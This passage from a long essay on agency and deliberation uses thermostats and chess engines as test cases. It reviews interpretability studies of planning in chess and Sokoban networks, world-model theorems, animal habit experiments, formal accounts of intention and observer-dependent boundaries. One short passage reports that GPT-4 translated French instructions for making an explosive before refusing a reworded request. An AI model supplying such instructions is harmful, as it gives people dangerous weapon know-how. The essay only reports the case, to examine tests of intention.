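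They started with 900,000 puzzles in which only one move wins, and kept 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. Each solution had at least three moves, two by the player and a reply in between. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then ran the network on the original puzzle and replaced its information about one square with the information from the altered board.

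If the network considers the player's second move when choosing the first, its choice should depend on information about the square where the second move would land. Replacing that information in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, identified the second move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

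These results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues studied look-ahead along a single line of play. They didn't test whether the network compares different lines, which would be closer to search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles that offered two moves of similar quality, each chosen by the network about half the time. Interfering with the landing square of the player's second move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as one would expect if it weighs both continuations. In longer puzzles, Cruz found traces of the player's fourth move, though the evidence was weaker for moves further ahead. He could not determine whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

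Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, analysed a newer Leela network. They broke its activity down into features, such as one that marks the squares an enemy rook defends, and identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's two preferred moves. The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.63%, or about three features. Lin and colleagues interpret the low overlap as parallel reasoning about the two moves.

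The separation alone is weaker evidence of search than it may seem. The network scores each move from the piece's starting and landing squares, so its design already favours keeping different moves apart. In one position, it gave a probability of only 28.8% to a queen move that delivered immediate checkmate, and 35.8% to a pawn capture. Removing one of the network's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the mate, raised the queen move's probability to 91.7%. An engine using minimax would have found the mate by examining every legal move.

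### When the network finds a move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a more serious difficulty for any criterion based on internal search. They worked out which move the Leela network would play if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", and 45.6% had solutions that ended in checkmate.

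The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found still worked in these positions. A probe could identify the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues altered a late layer to make the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In ordinary puzzles, the same change produced 519 new solutions and 129 new errors.

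Leela's training does not seem to have rewarded safe play over the correct move in the forgotten puzzles. Its policy learns to imitate the results of an external search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average, so training would have favoured that move if these positions had come up. In 97.0% of cases, the network also estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose.

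The network therefore had a good option and could evaluate it as better, but played a different move. Search, as defined here, includes acting on the best option found, so an observer who finds a search-like calculation inside a system also has to show that its result normally determines the action. In the forgotten puzzles, the result doesn't determine the move played.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

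The evidence is more complete for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported that probes could decode the directions in which a network would push the boxes, and that altering this information changed the network's actions.

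Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a similar network that had learned from rewards, without an explicit model of the game. They proposed three conditions for planning:

- The system forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

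For each square, their probes predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. A probe with only 160 parameters, reading the network's activity at that square alone, did far better than one given the board itself. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the network first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The network extended parts of a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

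Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network's channels are grids with one number for every square. In a channel for rightward pushes, for example, a high number means a box on that square will go right. The team identified 59 channels that hold the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Doing it to a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

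The connections between these channels extend a route by one square at a time, and so encode part of how boxes move. When a route reaches an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so that an alternative can develop. If two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to change the network in a predictable way. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they made the extending connections 1.4 times as strong.

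This network generates possible routes, rejects some that don't work, and acts on what remains. It also solved 4.7% more puzzles when it received the first view of the board ten times before acting, whereas a thermostat gains nothing from ten identical readings. It is less clear whether the network meets the definition that Hubinger and colleagues proposed, because it represents where the targets are but strengthens and weakens pieces of a route instead of scoring each complete plan. A definition modelled on engines like Stockfish may be too strict about what counts as an explicit objective.

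### World models in agents with many goals

Finding a world model inside a network takes a lot of work, and it would be easier to infer one from what the system can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents that succeed at a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have an internal model of the world. For these agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model because the world is its own best model.

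The term "world model" is ambiguous. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from predictive models to video generators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probability *P* that an action in one state leads to a given next state. Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the state fully and that the probabilities don't change over time.

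The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal may consist of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, or offer a choice between sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every such goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. An observer who knows only the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

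|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an agent knows that a faulty heater has a 70% chance of warming a room each time it is switched on, but an observer doesn't. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals for 100 attempts: the heater works more than *k* times, or it works at most *k* times. A competent agent chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 69 or less, and "at most *k*" when *k* is 70 or more. The observer can infer the probability from the value of *k* at which the agent's choice changes. A less competent agent may choose wrongly when the two goals are almost equally likely to succeed, which makes the estimate less precise.

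A few values show how the bound behaves:

| True probability, *P* | Sub-goals, *n* | Failure rate, *δ* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 10% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 10% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 10% | 0.02 |

An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. The last row shows that the model may miss rare events, since an error of 0.02 is twice the event's probability.

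With *n* = 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove that a better formula wouldn't help. For an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, they construct a policy that is optimal whatever the transition probability is, so nobody can recover that probability from the policy. For example, an agent that wants the room to be warmer at the next step should turn on the heater whether it works 60% or 99% of the time, as long as leaving it off is worse.

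They also tested how much the theorem depends on its assumptions by training agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The estimated probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random.

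The theorem is much stronger than the good regulator theorem, under which a constant response counts as a model. But Richens and colleagues point out that it proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The theorem would apply equally to a table listing the right action for every state and goal, because an observer could recover the same probabilities from its entries. Having a world model in this sense is therefore not evidence of search.

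Adapting to a new goal also doesn't guarantee adapting to a new environment. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. They show that adapting to these changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. An agent might therefore carry out any sequence of tasks in a heated house but fail when someone reverses the heater.

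The theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat, which can be set to a range of temperatures but can't take a goal such as "warm the room to 22 °C, then let it cool to 18 °C, then warm it again". Its success at holding one temperature doesn't imply that it has a model.

The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary chess engine either, since the engine pursues only one goal. Chess also breaks the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, because captured pieces don't return and pawns can't move backwards. The engine does have a world model, but we know this from the move generator its programmers wrote. A person who can follow a long list of errands, and a different list the next day, is much closer to the agent the theorem describes.

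## Tests for deliberate control

A chess engine and a person weighing up the cost of heating both have a world model and compare options before they act. If only the person's control is deliberate, these features can't be enough to make it so. Deliberate control depends on what a system expects its action to bring about and on how it currently values that result. Psychologists have tests for both that don't rely on verbal reports, because a rat can't explain why it presses a lever.

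### Removing the reason to act

*GOALIATH*, which presents a theory of goal-directed behaviour, reports two criteria from the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson. The belief criterion requires evidence that an agent knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* uses "deliberate action" for behaviour that meets two very similar requirements.

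*The three principles of action* describes tests for desire and belief. To test for desire, an experimenter makes the outcome less valuable, for example by letting a rat eat its fill of the food it gets by pressing a lever. To test for belief, the experimenter changes what the action does, so that pressing the lever stops the food. An animal that presses for the sake of the food should stop in both cases. If it carries on, the action is a habit, which a stimulus triggers without the animal evaluating the consequences.

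*Investigating habits* describes an early devaluation experiment by the psychologist Adams. Animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the animals developed an aversion to the reward. When they returned to the lever, it no longer produced anything. If it had still delivered the reward, even a habit would have faded as each press brought something unpleasant. With no reward delivered, an animal could press less only by combining what it knew about the lever with what it had since learned about the reward. Animals with moderate training did press less. But extensive training made animals insensitive to the change, a result that *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits to Adams and to a long series of replications.

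Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran both tests on mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. At first every press produced a drink. For the next day, a press produced a drink only after a variable wait of about 15 seconds. One group then spent 2 days with waits of about 30 seconds, and the other spent 7 days.

In the devaluation test, each mouse had free access to one flavour for 45 minutes, then spent 10 minutes at the lever without rewards. Each mouse did the test twice, once with the flavour it had worked for and once with the other. Mice with 2 days of training pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. Mice with 7 days of training pressed about equally often in both tests.

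In the other test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds without any pressing, and each press restarted the wait, so the best policy was not to press. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and received fewer drinks. When Manusky and colleagues inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, overtrained mice became sensitive to both changes again.

Anthony Dickinson argued in 1985 that a habit develops when an animal no longer experiences a correlation between how much it responds and how much reward it gets, not because of the amount of training in itself. The mouse experiment fits this explanation, since pressing twice as fast hardly shortens a 30-second wait.

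Other experiments have not found that longer training produces habits. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats responded to devaluation after 16 training sessions but not after 2 or 8, the reverse of the usual order. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people. One of them compared a group that averaged 1,897 responses in one day with a group that averaged 8,642 over three days.

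A person can also fail the devaluation test while acting for a reason. *The evaluation of devaluation* points out that people who are full may keep earning snacks because they plan to eat them later or think the experimenter wants a high score. Stopping is therefore better evidence of goal-directed action than continuing is of habit.

### Planning in the two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that yields evidence from almost every choice a person makes. Each trial begins with a choice between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a red screen 70% of the time and a blue one otherwise, while B usually leads to blue. Each screen offers two further options, with different chances of winning money. These chances change slowly, so the person always has something to learn.

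A model-free learner repeats whatever has led to a reward, without using knowledge of where A and B lead. A model-based learner works out what each symbol is worth from the screens it leads to. The two make different choices after an unusual transition. Suppose someone chooses A, happens to reach the blue screen and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner raises the value of the blue screen, say from 0.5 to 0.6, while red stays at 0.5. A is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the model-based learner switches to B.

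| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Usual screen, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual screen, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Unusual screen, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials. Reward made 14 of them more likely to repeat a choice. In 10, the effect of reward depended on the transition in the way expected from planning, and 7 people showed both effects. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to the choices, the median weight was 61% for the model-free strategy and 39% for the model-based one. So even in a simple laboratory task, a person's control seems to be only partly deliberate.

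The model-based pattern doesn't prove planning, however. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that model-free strategies can produce the same pattern under certain conditions. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, found that small changes to the design can also make model-free strategies look model-based. A habit might, for example, follow the rule "choose B if blue has just been rewarded or red has just gone unrewarded, and otherwise choose A", which reproduces the whole right-hand column of the table without calculating what either symbol is worth.

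### Heaters and chess moves

The thermostat fails the test for belief. Suppose its heater is disconnected and a second heater warms the room every 20 minutes, but each call for heat from the thermostat restarts the 20-minute wait. At 17 °C the thermostat calls for heat continually, so the second heater never comes on and the room stays cold. The overtrained mice similarly delayed their own drinks.

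Devaluation is harder to apply, because the result depends on what counts as making 20 °C less valuable. The thermostat keeps heating if the occupants have a fever and would prefer 16 °C, but stops if someone turns the dial to 16 °C. However, a thermostat responds to its dial even when its heater is disconnected, so this response doesn't depend on any expected result. At best, the thermostat appears to meet the desire criterion but not the belief criterion.

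A chess engine that searches can pass both tests, but a frozen network fails them. Suppose the engine can win either a knight or a pawn, and it goes for the knight because its evaluation function counts a knight as three pawns. If a programmer reduces the value of a knight to half a pawn, the engine goes for the pawn in its next search. It needs no practice games with the new values, just as the moderately trained mice needed no further experience of the lever. The engine also passes the test for belief, because it adapts to a new rule in its move generator.

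However, the engine passes only within chess, and only with help. Unlike a mouse, which learns for itself that it has had enough chocolate, the engine can't detect that knights have lost their value. Nothing that happens away from the board can lower the value it assigns to winning.

A person who works the heater by hand passes the tests if they leave it off once they no longer want a warm room, or once they know it is broken. They fail if they flick the switch every time they come home, whatever they want. The same person may heat the room deliberately one day and out of habit another, so the tests classify actions rather than systems.

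### Intended effects and side effects

Most actions have more consequences than the agent cares about, so a formal account of intention has to identify which of the expected consequences were reasons for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, begin with the action itself. An agent acts intentionally if it had at least two options and no other option had higher expected utility than the one it chose. A rock fails this test because it has only one option. A climber who is so upset by the thought of dropping a companion that he accidentally lets go of the rope also fails, because in their view he had no alternative at that moment.

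Their test for an intended effect asks what the agent would have done if the effect had been guaranteed anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this. In the simplest case, an agent that does *a* intends the outcome *o* if, for some alternative action *a*′,

E[*U* | *a*] ≤ E[*U* | *a*′, with *o* guaranteed]

where E[*U*] is the utility the agent expects, according to its own beliefs. If the alternative becomes just as good once *o* is certain, then *o* was the reason for choosing *a*.

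Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance payment is worth 100 units to Bob, the garage is worth 40, and he would give up 10 to spare the car. Burning the garage then yields 100 − 40 − 10 = 50, and leaving it alone yields 0. The next table shows how the comparison changes when one of these outcomes is guaranteed.

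| What is guaranteed | Utility if Bob starts the fire | Utility if he doesn't | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | |
| The insurance payment | 50 | 100 | Yes |
| The loss of Alice's car | 50 | −10 | No |
| A fire in the garage, with all its effects | 50 | 50 | Yes |

Bob would leave the garage alone if the insurers paid him anyway, so he intends the payment. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he foresaw it. He also intends the fire as a means, because a fire that started by itself would suit him equally well (last row).

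The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb where two people will have lunch and gains 50 units from each death. If one death were guaranteed, planting the bomb would still bring him 100 instead of 50, so neither death seems intended. They solve this by looking for the smallest set of effects that would remove his reason to act if they were all guaranteed. That set contains both deaths. If Louis had wanted only one person dead, the set would contain only that death, and the other would be a side effect.

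Which effects a person intends also depends on the alternatives. In another example, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is a job that pays the same and that his parents would prefer.

Ward and colleagues correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier account of which outcomes an agent intends. On that account, an intended outcome must be the best one that the agent's policy could lead to, but the agent needn't have any influence over it. Suppose a recommendation program is rewarded for keeping a user watching, and the best result for it is that the user falls asleep with the app on. The earlier account implies that the program intends the user to fall asleep, and doesn't intend the viewing that its own recommendations cause. Under Ward and colleagues'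 definition, the program intends the viewing but not the user's falling asleep. They prove that, under this definition, an agent intentionally causes only outcomes that it believes its decision will cause.

By this standard, a chess engine has intentions. Suppose it delivers checkmate with a move that also captures a pawn. If every other move also led to checkmate, the engine would have no reason to prefer this one. If every other move captured the pawn without giving checkmate, it would still play this one. It therefore intends the checkmate, and the capture is a side effect. The formal account separates a reason for acting from other consequences, but it takes the agent's utility function as given, so it can't distinguish a goal someone has chosen from one a programmer has written.

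Ward and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs. The observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent's policy changes. A program that had learned to play the video game CoinRun carried on to the end of the level when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so collecting the coin wasn't its reason for going there. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to self-treat, but recommended aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended to get the user help.

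Ward and colleagues also give a case where the test goes wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but it more likely refused because the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about. They prove that the test agrees with their main definition for agents that always adapt optimally and change their policy only when they gain by it, but few real systems are like that.

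If another heater keeps the room at 20 °C, a thermostat leaves its own heater off because its rule is to heat only when its sensor is below the set temperature. A careless observer could similarly conclude that its goal is a warm room, whatever the heat source. But if its sensor were in a cold corridor, it would keep heating the room even when the other heater was certain to keep it warm.

### Deliberation and appraisal in recent definitions

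*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) makes deliberation part of the definition of agency. An agent must be able to build a world model, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. In the paper's example, a person assigns a utility of −10 to getting wet and +5 to getting exercise, so walking to work in the rain has a utility of −5. With an 80% chance of rain, walking has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and the person takes the bus if its expected utility is higher.

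Adlam and colleagues exclude the thermostat as a simple reflex agent, which acts on its current reading by a fixed rule. Their definition doesn't exclude a chess engine, which has a model of the board, works out where each move leads and plays the best one. A strict reader might object that their definition of a world model includes the agent's own place in the world, while an engine's model records which pieces are its own and whose turn it is, but nothing about the computer it runs on. This seems a weak reason to exclude the engine, since Adlam and colleagues meant their conditions to be modest enough for artificial agents. They also assume that an agent's values are fixed.

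Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, adds a kind of appraisal. The paper, a theoretical work from the company Wyrde AI with no experiments, lists five elements that every agent must have at least in part:

- perception of the situation
- intent, or what the system is committed to
- "affective-conative inference", which weighs what matters now in the light of those commitments
- constraint on what the system may do
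- feedback that revises the other elements

A thermostat has a sensor, a setting and feedback, but it has nothing to weigh, so it fails the appraisal requirement. A chess engine seems closer to meeting it. Ferreira calls a self-play game agent autonomous, and only systems with all five elements, including appraisal, can qualify as autonomous agents. The requirement therefore doesn't exclude all game programs, although it is unclear whether scoring a position in pawns amounts to weighing what matters.

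Ferreira reserves "complete" agency for systems that also decide whether and when to act. An ordinary chess engine probably doesn't reach this level, because it moves whenever it is its turn. A person in a cold room, by contrast, can turn on the heater, ask whether anyone else is cold, wait for the sun to come out, or decide the matter isn't worth thinking about.

### Deciding how much to think

That last option involves a decision about deliberation itself, which might be something that only the person can make. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave such decisions a formal treatment around 1990. They regarded a computation as an action, whose benefit is that it may lead to a better choice and whose cost is the time it takes:

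value of computation = expected utility of the choice made afterwards − expected utility of the choice one would make now − cost of the time

Thinking has value only if it might change what one does. Suppose a chess player thinks that one move gives a 60% chance of winning. Another move seems to give 55%, but a closer look would show it to be either 45% or 65%, with equal probability. Half the time, the player would switch and gain 5 percentage points, so the closer look is worth 2.5 points. The player should take it only if the time spent lowers the chance of winning by less than that. If the closer look could only reveal 52% or 58%, it would be worth nothing, because the player would choose the first move either way.

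Chess engines already do something similar. Stockfish sets a time limit for each move based on the time left on its clock. It searches for longer if its best move so far keeps changing or its score falls, and moves almost at once if it has only one legal move. These are rules of thumb that programmers tuned by testing, not calculations of the value of each computation. But Russell and Wefald used their theory to guide the search of an Othello program, so a game program can make such calculations too.

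People, on the other hand, don't obviously do much better than rules of thumb. Calculating how long to think takes time, as does calculating whether that calculation is worthwhile, so at some point anyone has to stop without calculating whether to. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models animals as choosing between fast habits and slower, more accurate deliberation. An animal that has pressed a lever many times has little left to learn from thinking about it, which would explain why extensive training produces habits.

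The same reasoning changes how to interpret results from the two-step task. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found, in simulations, that planning does not improve accuracy on the original version, so someone who relies on past rewards there may be making a sensible choice about effort. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* therefore also uses data from a newer version, in which planning earns more reward. Deciding how much to deliberate doesn't by itself distinguish a person from a chess engine, although a person can decide what is worth thinking about across a wider range of subjects, including fuel bills as well as chess positions.

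### Changing one's own ends

A chess engine that controls how long it searches still searches only for ways to win. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, treat this limit as an important difference between natural agents and current AI. Humans and other natural agents form and modify their end goals as well as their plans, whereas AI systems get their goals mostly from people and choose only sub-goals and ways to carry them out.

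Chai and Railton describe agents by the degree to which they have seven capacities, rather than by a definition that excludes engines. The capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch, like a thermostat, has hardly any of them. An engine scores well on planning and decision-making, but poorly on learning if its program never changes. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, scores higher overall. It even learned what makes a position good, although its designers gave it the goal of winning.

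A chess engine's search uses an evaluation function to compare positions but cannot change that function. When a person deliberates, comparing options can change the values they use to judge them. For example, someone who starts by asking how to heat a room cheaply may conclude that they care too much about comfort, and decide to live with 17 °C and give away the money they save.

A sceptic can reply that this person's ends never changed. On this view, they always valued both comfort and generosity, and thinking only showed them how to satisfy a single, more complicated utility function. An observer with enough freedom in choosing the function can redescribe any change of mind this way. The devaluation test doesn't settle the matter, because a mouse that is full of chocolate wants it less without having decided to. To find evidence that a person has revised their ends, an experimenter would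 have to leave the person's needs and circumstances alone, offer only an argument, and see whether their preferences changed across many situations that the argument didn't mention.

Programmers could also add a routine that rewrites an engine's evaluation function, for instance so that it aims for a close game against a child. They would have to supply the standard for deciding when to do this. The engine's position would be partly similar to a person's, since a person's standards come from evolution and upbringing. The remaining difference is in how many of its standards a system can revise through its own reasoning. This is a difference of degree, but a very large one for an ordinary engine, which can revise none of them.

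Whether deliberation requires revisable ends is also debatable. Adlam and colleagues cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's emphasis on reflecting on one's own motives, but someone whose values never change would still meet the conditions they set. Such a person could spend an hour carefully comparing heating bills, and it would be odd to deny that they were deliberating. The ability to revise ends therefore does distinguish people from chess engines, but the difference may be more in self-government than in deliberation.

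### Goals that come from staying alive

Another way to separate the person from the engine is to ask where a goal comes from. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, base their account of agency on organisms, which have to keep rebuilding the parts that keep them going. A designer or user gives a thermostat its function, whereas an organism's processes have a function because they help maintain the organism that makes them possible. If these processes fail, the organism dies, so it has its own standard of success and failure.

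López-Díaz and Gershenson don't regard stability as enough, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep up a stable pattern. They distinguish four conditions:

- Autonomy means that a system regenerates the structures that constrain its own processes, while exchanging matter with its surroundings.
- Goal-directedness means that it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive.
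- Agency means that it also adjusts its dealings with the environment in anticipation of possible futures.
- Open-endedness means that it can reconstruct the norms and variables that define its future survival.

Neither the thermostat nor the engine qualifies as an agent by this route. The engine anticipates its opponent's replies, but it doesn't produce or repair anything it is made of, and losing every game would not affect whether it continued to exist. The person needs to stay warm to survive, and can act before getting cold.

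The account gives a clear reason to rank the person above the engine, but it may also favour organisms that don't deliberate. A single cell that prepares for a coming change in its surroundings could qualify without comparing any options. The account also has trouble explaining human ends that don't serve survival. A hunger striker deliberately acts against their body's needs, and someone who gives away their heating money may end up colder. A defender could reply that such ends grew out of a life that had to maintain itself, but this makes the link between self-maintenance and a particular decision very indirect.

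López-Díaz and Gershenson call the origin of goals one diagnostic dimension among several, insufficient on its own to separate every organism from every possible machine. If a chess engine had to win games to pay for its electricity and spare parts, and ordered and fitted the parts itself, it would have something to lose, and its goal of winning would help keep it running. Yet it could still choose each move by the same search as before.

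## How the verdict depends on the chosen boundary and goal

A chess engine that wins games to pay for its own spare parts maintains itself only if we count the computer, and not just the program, as part of the engine. Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this one, which together make up the observer's frame.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) is the main source of four conditions for agency. A system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. Before applying any of these conditions to a thermostat, an observer has to make a choice, such as where to draw its boundary or what to count as its goal.

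The boundary around a thermostat may contain only the device on the wall, or the heater as well. If the dial is inside the boundary, 20 °C is the thermostat's own goal, and if it is outside, the setting is an instruction the thermostat receives. Abel and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or as a separate object, depending on what the person is doing with it.

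One illustration of the source of action contrasts a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall's movement originates in the ball and its operator. An observer who models the metal strip inside a thermostat might say that cold air bends the strip and closes the switch, which makes the thermostat look like the wall. Another observer, whose model contains only a reading, a rule and a switch, would say that the rule closes the switch. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the thermostat passes only if the model's variables include its designers' choice of rule.

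An observer can find goals too easily. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C behaves as if that were its goal. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. The observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals are meaningful.

A thermostat switches the heater on when the room cools, so it is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in its rule does. The systems theorist Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, so what matters is what it adapts to.

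### The argument and its weakest premise

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system has agency if and only if it meets the four conditions.
2. Whether it meets each condition depends on a choice by the observer.
3. Nothing about the system makes one choice the correct one.
4. Therefore, whether a system has agency depends on the observer's choices.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a system could fail at least one condition in every frame even if its result on each condition varied between frames. For example, if something else causes the rock's movements in every frame where the rock has a goal, then the rock has no agency in any frame. Abel and colleagues also limit their claims about the four conditions to "nearly all" systems, to "many", or to particular cases. The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that the verdict can vary for many systems.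 They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

The third premise is the most open to doubt, and Barandiaran and colleagues reject it. They hold that an agent must define its own boundary and its own norms, as a cell does by producing its membrane and the reactions that keep it alive. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. In *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, Winning (2019) takes the related position that agents are real relative to a perspective, but that this perspective need not come from outside them.

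The regress is a good reason to think that some boundaries exist without an observer, but it doesn't show that every agent's boundary does. It could stop at a living person, who then draws a boundary around a thermostat. The third premise is therefore doubtful for a cell or a person but much more plausible for a thermostat or a chess engine. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that neither machine is a genuine agent.

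### Three boundaries around a chess engine

Many chess programs use an opening book, a stored list of moves for the start of the game. Suppose that the book supplies the first 10 of an engine's 40 moves and the search finds the other 30, and that each is the best of 32 legal moves. A programmer then writes a new rule into the move generator but leaves the book alone. The results depend on what counts as the engine:

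| Boundary | Moves chosen | Optimisation power | Moves that can adapt to the new rule | Could decide to let a child win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search program alone | 30 | 150 bits | 30 of 30 | No |
| Program, book and clock | 40 | 200 bits | 30 of 40 | No |
| All of these and the person who starts it | 40 | 200 bits | 30, or 40 if the person switches off the book | Yes |

Counting the opening book and clock as part of the engine makes it rate as more powerful but less adaptable, although the games are identical. If the clock is outside the boundary and an arbiter takes five minutes off it, the program adapts to this disturbance by playing faster. With the clock inside the boundary, the same act counts as tampering with the engine itself.

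Abel and colleagues cite the computer scientist Nan Jiang's point that one can also draw the boundary of a learning program inside its neural network, around only the last few layers instead of all of them. This choice affects how to describe the "forgotten puzzles", in which a chess network had the right move at an intermediate layer but played another. If the boundary encloses the whole network, the system chose badly, but if it comes after that layer, the system found the right move and something outside it changed the result.

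Adding the person makes the largest difference, because the combined system can give up the aim of winning. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that a system made up of people and machines can qualify as an autonomous agent under the approach of Barandiaran and colleagues, but not under one based on intentions. However, a person who presses "start" and leaves the room contributes nothing to the later moves. The combined system can abandon its goal only because the person could already do so alone. Similarly, the thermostat with its designers passes a test that the designers would pass without it.

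### Whether the room regulates the thermostat

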